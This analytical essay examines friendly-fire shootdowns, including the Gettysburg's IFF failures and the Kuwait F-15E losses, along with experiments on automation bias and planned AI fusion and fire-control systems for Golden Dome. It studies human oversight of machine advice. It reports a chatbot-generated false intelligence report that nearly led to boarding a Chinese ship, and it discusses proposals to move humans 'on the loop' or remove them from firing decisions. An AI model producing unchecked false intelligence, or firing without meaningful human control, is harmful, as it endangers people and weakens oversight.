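Better knowledge of the flight plan could have made up for some of the missing data, but the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. It had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its operators did not understand when the aircraft would return. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a ten-day pre-deployment joint exercise to two days. An official on the group's staff told investigators there had been no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

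### How a missing input disappears from the picture

If a radar fails completely, tracks vanish from the fused display and somebody will probably notice. An IFF fault is easier to miss because the aircraft still appears with the correct position and speed, and only its identity is missing. An enemy missile also appears without an identity, because it doesn't answer IFF queries either.

Suppose that ten friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile, and that a working IFF system gets replies from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Before the query, the odds are 10 to 1 against a missile. A missile is 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply, so silence changes the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of a missile. If the system is broken, friendly aircraft and missiles are equally silent, so the odds should stay at 10 to 1 against a missile, but the operator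 sees the same unanswered query.

Intermittent faults are harder to notice than complete ones. If IFF loses the replies of one friendly aircraft in five, the other four still appear as friendly and the equipment seems to work. An operator who knew about the fault would treat a missing reply as only about five times more likely from a missile than from a friendly aircraft, which would leave the odds at roughly 2 to 1 against a missile. The Gettysburg's faults were intermittent. Crew members described replies that failed to display, failed to match the right track, or stayed on the screen after they were out of date.

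In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described how the faults may have combined. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed informants. They said an operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet earlier in its flight, and the ship then shut down much of its radar coverage so that the helicopter could land safely. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a "vampire", the code word for an incoming missile.

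A gap in radar coverage can cause this kind of mistake even if IFF has worked until then. An aircraft that reappears may get a new track, which won't carry the old track's identity unless the software or an operator links the two. In this case, the earlier IFF reply could have identified the jet only if someone had realised that the new track was the same aircraft.

Eyer also reports that the Aegis program handling these data sometimes held up three kinds of message: IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from electronic-warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar signals. One such operator had recognised the jet but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. If Eyer is right, this was a shared-cause failure, and the crew could have mistaken the missing IFF, Link 16 and electronic-warfare data for three independent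 signs of an enemy missile. The published findings confirm problems with IFF and Link 16, but the account of the stuck electronic-warfare report depends on Eyer's informants. The informants also said that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, which would be a separate fault.

Aegis has an automatic safeguard that, according to Eyer, queries a target's encrypted IFF before firing and blocks the launch if it receives a valid reply. But if the system does not receive or process the reply, it allows the launch. Engineers could instead block every launch when the IFF system is not working, but then an IFF fault could leave the ship defenceless during a missile attack.

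A safer remedy is to show the condition of each source beside the track, so that "no reply" looks different from "IFF unreliable". The software could test IFF continuously by checking whether aircraft known to be friendly were still replying, as NORAD used filler messages to check its lines. If a few replies were missing, it could warn the crew that IFF might be failing before an unidentified jet approached the ship.

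### Why nobody stopped the second missile

The strike group's staff on the carrier learned of the mistake almost at once. At 11:25 p.m., the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track the crew had labelled a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing on friendly aircraft, but the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the battle for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire. Eyer's informants said someone on the carrier had announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

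The Navy calls this arrangement "command by negation". The cruiser could fire without the admiral's approval, but the admiral or the battle watch captain could intervene to stop it. In effect, they were on the loop, though they were supervising another crew rather than a machine. They had some correct information and full authority to stop the cruiser, but it fired the second missile before either of them intervened.

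Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The first finding is convincing for the hours before the shootdown, when anyone who knew about the IFF fault could have warned the new watch, but less so for the minute between the shots, when a correction had to get from the carrier to the cruiser over a noisy voice circuit.

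U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The same problem occurred on the Vincennes in 1988, when an officer called out that the approaching aircraft might be commercial and nobody followed up.

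### The captain and the software

The investigation placed most of the blame on Hodges. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), it judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available to the crew as a whole. It also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited his options, and that his team had been unable to restore his grasp of the situation. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that his standard two-year tour had ended. The Navy would not say whom it had punished.

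Breaking Defense also reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That resembles the automation bias that Hawley found among Patriot crews, but the circumstances differed. Operators could reasonably rely on IFF if nobody had told them it was faulty. The crew as a whole had much less excuse, because several members knew that the system failed often. Business Insider adds that early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that let the cruiser work with other units.

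After the shootdown, the Navy discovered that the IFF software fault extended beyond the Gettysburg and other cruisers. A Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board". More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and the Navy had found several Aegis software faults that put crews at risk. It spent more than $55 million correcting them and began 15 training initiatives. In December 2025 officials said the corrections were still under way.

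Hodges and the software could both be at fault. He had to weigh the evidence before firing, but another captain whose ship had the same software fault could have received the same misleading picture. Replacing one captain did not reduce that risk on other ships. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from the equipment's condition and the crews' limited proficiency.

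Like the Gettysburg, a German warship in the Red Sea targeted a friendly aircraft, mistakenly engaging an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### The drone at Port Shuaiba

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, an Iranian drone hit an American outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens more. It was the deadliest strike on American troops in the war.

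An Army investigation identified the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed that had "evaded" defence systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). An unnamed official described the findings on 1 December, before the Army had published them. The official's account omits the time of the strike and the names of the radars and weapons that should have protected the port.

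The drone may have got past those defences because sensors never detected it or because a crew dismissed it as harmless, either of which would be a miss. A crew may also have recognised the drone but had nothing to fire at it, which would be a failure of defence rather than warning. Officers stationed at the port told the Associated Press that their commanders had sent them there knowing that it lacked defences against drones. If so, even a perfect warning could not have stopped the drone, though it might have saved lives by sending people to shelter.

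A low-flying drone can leave little time for either response. By the same horizon formula that applies to gliders, a radar at ground level can detect an object at an altitude of 100 metres from about 36 km away. At 500 km/h, a drone would cover that distance in about four minutes. Hills and buildings could reduce the warning time further.

### Three F-15Es the next morning

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March (11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington). All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also listed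 all three as lost to friendly fire.

*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine on 3 March, cited people familiar with the case who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. They said that missiles fired from the ground, which the term "air defences" suggests, were no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal's sources said a single Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three F-15s, a claim Janes described as uncorroborated. A former US fighter pilot thought the crews' survival pointed to heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind.

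New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the shootdown to AI and discussed Patriot's software. No published finding supports that link, and the missiles did not come from a Patriot battery if a fighter pilot fired them.

It is harder to explain why the pilot did not recognise the American jets. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, as The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out, but nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' equipment was on or whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried it. It is also unclear whether the aircraft were sharing data over Link 16. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that, if genuine, shows the Kuwaiti jet close enough for its pilot to have identified an F-15E by sight.

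The Kuwaitis had reason to expect an air attack. According to Janes, Iranian F-5 pilots claimed to have bombed Camp Buehring, a base in northern Kuwait, and to have confused Kuwaiti forces so badly that they shot down the F-15s. The pilots had an obvious motive to claim credit for the American losses, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft the same week.

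A US aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026, and the military was still investigating two days later, according to Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

### A lower threshold or better evidence

The deaths at Port Shuaiba would have given any air-defence crew in Kuwait a reason to fire sooner next time, although firing sooner puts more friendly aircraft at risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Kuwaiti forces as on edge after the attack, but nobody has shown that this influenced the pilot.

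Suppose the defenders' sensitivity (d′) is 2. If they set the threshold to catch 90% of hostile aircraft, they will treat about 24% of friendly ones as hostile. Lowering the threshold to catch 98% would raise that share to about 52%. With a sensitivity of 4, they could catch 98% while misidentifying fewer than 3% of friendly aircraft.

A lower threshold might not have helped at Port Shuaiba. It would have mattered only if a sensor had picked up some trace of the drone and a person or program had judged the trace too weak to report. If no radar could detect the drone, the port needed better sensor coverage. If it had no weapon that could stop the drone, it needed one as well.

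A stricter rule for firing might have saved the F-15Es. The former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should move close enough to identify the aircraft by sight, and should not fire if it shows no hostile intent. This takes time and brings the pilot closer to a possible enemy. If the video is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot was already close enough to look, so identifying the aircraft might have taken only a few more seconds.

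A higher threshold would probably have saved the jet that the Gettysburg shot down, but it could also have let a real cruise missile through. A working IFF system would have reduced the danger to the jets without that risk. Until engineers repaired the system, the crew's best option was to give less weight to a missing IFF reply, but the operators who took over that night could do so only if somebody told them about the fault.

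## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's warning

In an experiment, researchers can control how often a machine is wrong and what people know about it, then count how often people overrule it. Shootdowns like the Gettysburg's can't be used to measure this rate, because investigators mostly study the cases that went wrong. In experiments, many people give way to a machine that is wrong, especially when they are unsure of their own answer.

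### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The largest of these experiments to use a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails and practised five times. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The recommendations were right about half the time.

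People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the adviser's influence, because advice that is right half the time contradicts a person in only about half the rounds. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements. Switching was often reasonable, because in the practice rounds they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

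Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a middling amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The drop among those with the most background depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

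In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. About half of those rounds had correct advice, so the estimated rates when the AI was wrong were about twice as high, at 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

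The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in training. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, although the estimates of 8% and 18% adjust for this.

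The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and concludes that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the totals roughly match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice. The "rejections" therefore apparently include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

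### Too much trust and too little

People tend to check a machine less when it has been reliably right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

That trust builds quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

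Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. In nuclear warning, where nearly all alarms are false, an officer who followed this pattern and ignored nearly all alarms at random would also ignore nearly all real attacks. NORAD's crews seem to have avoided this by routinely checking alarms rather than judging them by instinct.

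Researchers can separate the effects of false alarms from those of misses by changing the machine's threshold as well as its overall accuracy. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) did this with an automatic target detector in a drone simulator. Lowering the threshold of such a detector causes more false alarms, which tire people, while raising it causes more misses, so people can't safely relax when the detector is silent.

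People perform worse with an aid that is wrong often enough than with no aid at all. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, citing a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, puts the break-even point at a reliability of around 75%, or a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35. An aid has that sensitivity if it catches 75% of targets and raises false alarms for 25% of non-targets. Other papers cite the same review for a figure of 70%. People may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

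Targets are common in most laboratory tasks, but real attacks are extremely rare, so designers should not treat 75% as an acceptable minimum for missile warning.

### Less time to check

The US Navy had to decide what role computer advice would play when it planned a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. The students worked from a printed table, once with symbols ranking the computer's three best choices and once without.

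The ranking made the students significantly faster but no more accurate overall. For half of them, the briefing included intelligence that the computer hadn't considered and that made its first choice wrong. Those students made significantly more mistakes than the ones with a correct ranking, yet took about as long to decide, so apparently the conflict did not make them stop and think. Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype, in which software listed the missiles that could reach the target and left the choice to the operator.

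That experiment measured speed without imposing a deadline. In a separate study of missile-strike planning, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but the way they solved the problem didn't change significantly.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, varied the time more precisely. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

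The system's help improved accuracy at every speed, with the largest gain at two seconds. But people using the system did worse on average than the system alone, and most of them failed to correct its mistakes. They did not accept significantly more of those mistakes when rushed, but each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The faces had also disappeared before the verdict appeared, so people could not check it against them.

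Relying more on a machine when rushed can be sensible. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, the machine is right 92.3% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

(0.923 × 0.2) / (0.923 × 0.2 + 0.077 × 0.8) = 75%.

If haste cuts the person's accuracy to 60%, the machine is right in 89% of disagreements. But this calculation assumes that matches and mismatches are equally common, as they were in the experiment, so it would badly mislead an officer looking at an alarm on an ordinary day, when a real attack is extremely unlikely.

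*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, also found a statistically significant increase in reliance on the advice under time pressure. AI help made up for some of the accuracy people lost by rushing, but time pressure also seemed to worsen the effects of wrong advice.

### Remedies

Having people judge before they see the machine's answer is the most obvious remedy for overtrust, but it does not reliably protect them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants, and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Eight pictures appeared for about two thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. Participants then saw one picture again without its mark and had to recall whether it showed an enemy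 or a civilian. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58% of their identifications in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those trials fell from about 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot's introduction had warned them that it could make mistakes, but they received no feedback that would have shown them it was useless.

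The experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Hua and colleagues also asked people for a first answer before giving them advice. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much worse people would have done that way. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which methods that forced people to think reduced over-trust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Making a first judgment also takes time, and an operator with ten seconds may not have enough time to make one and then reconsider it after seeing the advice.

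Cummings and Guerlain describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots given accurate advice about ice on their aircraft did better than those given none, but pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended displays that present information without telling the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, calls this "information-driven support". In the Tomahawk experiment, removing the ranking improved accuracy only when the ranking was wrong, and it slowed people down without improving their overall accuracy.

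**Explaining the recommendation.** *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations from a large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. The explanations made people follow the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change accuracy. The most persuasive version also made people much slower. A persuasive explanation of why a track is hostile could therefore slow a crew down and make a mistake harder to spot.

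In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing people a model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but didn't make their joint decisions with the model more accurate. The two-stage detection model would predict this lack of improvement if people had no evidence of their own to combine with the machine's.

Warning people that the machine can err takes almost no time, but the results are mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people who read that AI systems are "not infallible" were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice after learning that the system was unreliable. The AI in the first study always made its mistakes on the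 same kind of sample, which may have made them easier to notice.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they still made some errors. The result supports Hawley's complaint that Patriot drills rarely included a wrong label.

Injecting faults into a live warning system would be dangerous, as the 1979 incident showed when test data appeared on NORAD's screens. A simulator avoids that risk, but its drills would need to include convincing simulations of real attacks as well as false alarms. Otherwise, crews might learn to assume that every strange display is a test.

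### From the laboratory to a warning crew

None of these experiments used serving missile-warning crews. The nearest evidence from senior officers is a survey that Lushenko conducted at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Officers rated their trust in AI in imaginary wars. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. The officers also preferred systems that left people some control. These answers suggest sensible attitudes, but they don't show what the same officers would do if they had a minute to respond to an alarm.

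Expertise reduces automation bias, but the radiologists' results show that experts are still prone to it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that a system's interface can contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model also showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

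Higher stakes may not make people more likely to overrule a machine's mistake. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong. The difference was only a trend, and no laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear alarm.

Warning crews have advantages that most participants lacked. The NORAD and SAC officers who rejected the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 could look at raw sensor reports and telephone other command posts. Holbrook's participants had only a robot's assessment and their fading memory of a picture. Their reversal rates of 58% and 67% therefore probably overstate how often a well-informed crew with several minutes would reverse its decision. The rates may better predict the behavior of a Patriot operator with no data link and ten seconds to decide.

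The rarity of attacks is harder to adjust for. In these experiments the machine was wrong in 8% to 50% of cases, and sessions often lasted less than half an hour. An operator may see software label thousands of ordinary launches correctly before it makes a serious mistake, and could come to trust it more than participants did in any of the experiments. But every nuclear attack warning so far has been false, so crews also have good reason to disbelieve one.

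Most of the experiments measure whether people accept bad advice, so they can't test the danger that people will miss a real attack. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect failures to act when a machine gives no prompt. A crew would make this kind of error if it trusted a classifier that gave no warning while faint signs of an attack appeared in the raw data.

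## The AI fusion and fire-control systems being built

The United States is buying software that would advise warning and air-defence crews, much as the machines in the experiments advised their users. Some of it could act without a crew. The largest programme is Golden Dome, which the Trump administration launched in January 2025. It is a planned network of sensors, satellites and interceptors to defend the US homeland against missiles. Officials and companies tend to announce contracts, tests and working equipment in similar terms, so the table separates them.

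| System | Stage by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Low-orbit satellites for tracking missiles and relaying data | Some in orbit, with the July 2026 batch still under test in August |
| 36 more satellites for missile warning, tracking and defence | Ordered in July 2026 |
| Golden Dome's command-and-control software | Two live-fire exercises |
| Interceptors based in space | Agreements to build prototypes by 2028 |
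| AI engine to fuse sensor data with intelligence reports | Call for proposals, which closed on 24 September 2026 |

### Satellites in low orbit

The main US warning satellites watch from about 36,000 km above the equator. The US military's Space Development Agency is putting larger numbers of smaller satellites into much lower orbits. From 1,000 km up, a glider directly below looks about 1,300 times as bright as it does from 36,000 km, because brightness falls with the square of distance.

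Each low satellite covers a small part of the Earth and soon passes out of range, so several have to track each missile in turn. The fusion program gets better data but has to match more reports. Because the new satellites also use infrared, they don't count as a second kind of sensor.

The Space Development Agency's satellite programme is behind schedule. The Pentagon launched six satellites to improve missile tracking in February 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability*). The agency launched its first 21 operational satellites in September 2025 and hoped they would be useful to commanders within four to six months (Albon, 2025, *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*). Launches resumed in July 2026 after delays and watchdog criticism, and Congress was considering dissolving the agency into the Space Force (Novelly,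 2026, *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*).

The July launch carried 21 more satellites, which Smith (2026) explains in *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* are meant to relay data over fast links. They can deliver a missile track to its users sooner, but they don't detect missiles. Jewett (2026) reports in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* that by late August, the satellites' checks in orbit were going faster after a slow start.

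Also in July, the agency ordered 36 more satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). According to Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats*, some are for warning and tracking and others are for missile defence, which needs a track accurate enough to guide an interceptor. On the ground, the Space Force has spent several years developing software called FORGE to process data from its infrared warning satellites.

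### Removing false tracks

Developers can remove false tracks, such as those caused by radar interference, by training a classifier on past tracks that analysts have labelled real or false. The classifier might learn that real missiles accelerate smoothly, or that a real object usually appears on every sensor in a position to detect it. It then scores each new track and hides those that score too low.

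Northrop Grumman, a large US defence contractor, was working on machine learning for this purpose in 2024. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the company announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to bring AI into air and missile defence. BAE and Scale AI have a similar partnership. These are agreements to build software, so they don't show that it works.

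Suppose a filter removes 99% of false tracks and 1% of real ones. A crew that would have faced 1,000 false tracks now faces ten and can examine each properly. But the filter also deletes one real missile track in 100 before anyone sees it, so the crew can't correct the mistake. Dimming doubtful tracks would be safer than deleting them, though it would leave more clutter on the screen.

A filter might not have prevented a Patriot battery from shooting down the F/A-18 in 2003, even if Hawley is right that the battery fired at a false track. Riggs's sources said the track was unlike any false track the crews had seen before, so a classifier trained on the earlier ones could have failed to filter it out.

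### Five seconds to the screen

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that combines live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports. The system, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is meant to continuously update a picture of space and missile threats and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

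New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The engine would normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but it must handle bursts of 5 gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times as much. A large attack might cause such a burst.

DIU sets numbers for speed and volume but none for the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. It requires companies to document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. Evidence that a product is more accurate than existing systems, or that it works on realistic test cases, would help a bid stand out but isn't required. Bidders are to demonstrate their software in an unclassified setting, so the demonstration can't show how the software handles real classified reports.

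The five seconds cover only the time between data arriving and appearing on the screen. In Blair's schedule, crews take about three minutes to judge a satellite report, and bringing in the president and advisers can take five more. Cutting the display delay from five seconds to two would add less than 1% to the seven minutes a president has after the briefing. In November 1979, officers needed almost six minutes to agree that a simulated attack was false, and a faster display would not have shortened their telephone calls. Saving three seconds matters much more when an air-defence crew has ten seconds to decide, or when a machine fires automatically.

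DIU wants the engine's alerts to carry confidence scores and support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The amount of human control would therefore depend on whoever connected the engine to other systems. For example, an analyst might respond to a score of 95% by telephoning a radar site, or the score might trigger an automatic response.

DIU also requires "data provenance", a record of where each piece of information came from. This is one of the most useful parts of the call, because intelligence reports can repeat what a sensor has already reported. On an ordinary day, one alarm from the illustrative sensor in the discussion of signal detection theory leaves the odds at 100 to 1 against an attack. If somebody writes an intelligence report based on that alarm, and the engine treats the report as an equally strong second source, the odds become 100 to 1 in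 favour. The provenance record would prevent this only if it traced the report back to the original sensor, rather than just labelling it "classified report", and the software then discounted the repeated evidence.

### An AI-written report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military began planning to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. According to the report, which circulated across the military, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the case on 18 September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The case did not involve missile warning, but the report was the kind of document that DIU's engine would read.

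*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Officials found the mistake when they looked at the underlying intelligence, after military aircraft had taken off and while armed personnel were preparing to board.

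CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and the military had not yet boarded the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst might doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same answer formatted as a standard intelligence report looks as though people have checked it. Officials found the error by going back to the source material, much as the crews of 1979 and 1980 had compared their displays with the sensors. The officials had time to do this before anyone boarded the ship, but missile-warning officers might have only a few minutes to check a similar report.

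### Hitting a rocket while it burns

Some of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors could leave people only seconds to decide, even against a missile that is still almost half an hour from its target. The Space Force wants some to hit missiles in the boost phase, while the engines are still burning. A burning rocket is bright and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, explain that an interceptor can reach such a missile only while it is under thrust, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it close enough. The time left for a decision is

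burn time − time to detect and track the missile − the interceptor's flight time.

Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds and the satellites need 60 seconds to produce a usable track. An interceptor 600 km away, travelling at an average of 6 km per second, needs 100 seconds to arrive, which leaves 20 seconds. If fusion software takes five of those seconds to display the track, a person has 15 left to decide, or 18 if the software takes only two. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the seconds DIU refers to matter.

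A government could give its crews more time to decide by putting more interceptors in orbit. If crews had another 20 seconds, an interceptor would have to reach the missile in 80 seconds, so it could be no more than 480 km away. Each interceptor would cover 64% of the previous area, and the system would need about 56% more of them. The attacker could remove the extra time by building missiles that burn for 20 seconds less.

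The Space Force is also developing space-based interceptors for the midcourse phase, when the missile coasts through space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. That phase lasts much longer, so a person would have more time to decide, but the missile may have released decoys by then.

Firing early also leaves less time to identify the rocket. Hundreds of rockets carry satellites or people into orbit every year, and in the first minute an unfamiliar one may look like a missile. In 1995, a Norwegian rocket caused an alarm even though its launch had been announced. Shooting down another country's peaceful rocket could kill its crew or start a war.

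### Approving shots, supervising them or leaving them to the machine

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that hypersonic salvos and mass attacks leave so little time that the command systems defending against them must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

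Porter is right about individual shots. If 200 missiles rise together and a crew has 20 seconds, it has a tenth of a second for each, so software would have to choose which interceptor attacks which missile. But a person could still make one decision for the whole attack, whether to let the system fire. Twenty seconds is enough time to say yes or no, though not to telephone a radar site or look for a fault. A person who approved the defence that quickly would mostly be trusting the display, so most of the useful judgment would have to come before the launch.

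In August 2025, Pentagon officials showed companies slides on an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining how it would work in practice, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). Some contractors prefer a supervisory role for people. At a separate event, Dan Wald, director of AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, described moving the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" for fire control. In his description, AI would recommend how to use the interceptors, and the number of people needed would fall from a dozen to two.

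That is the size of a Patriot van's crew in 2003, which proved too small to monitor everything that mattered. Better software would do more of the monitoring for the supervisors, but it would not replace a colleague who knows that a sensor is faulty or that a friendly aircraft is due. If the system fires unless somebody stops it, two supervisors would have 20 seconds to notice an error, agree on it and intervene, which is less time than the carrier group's staff had between the Gettysburg's two shots.

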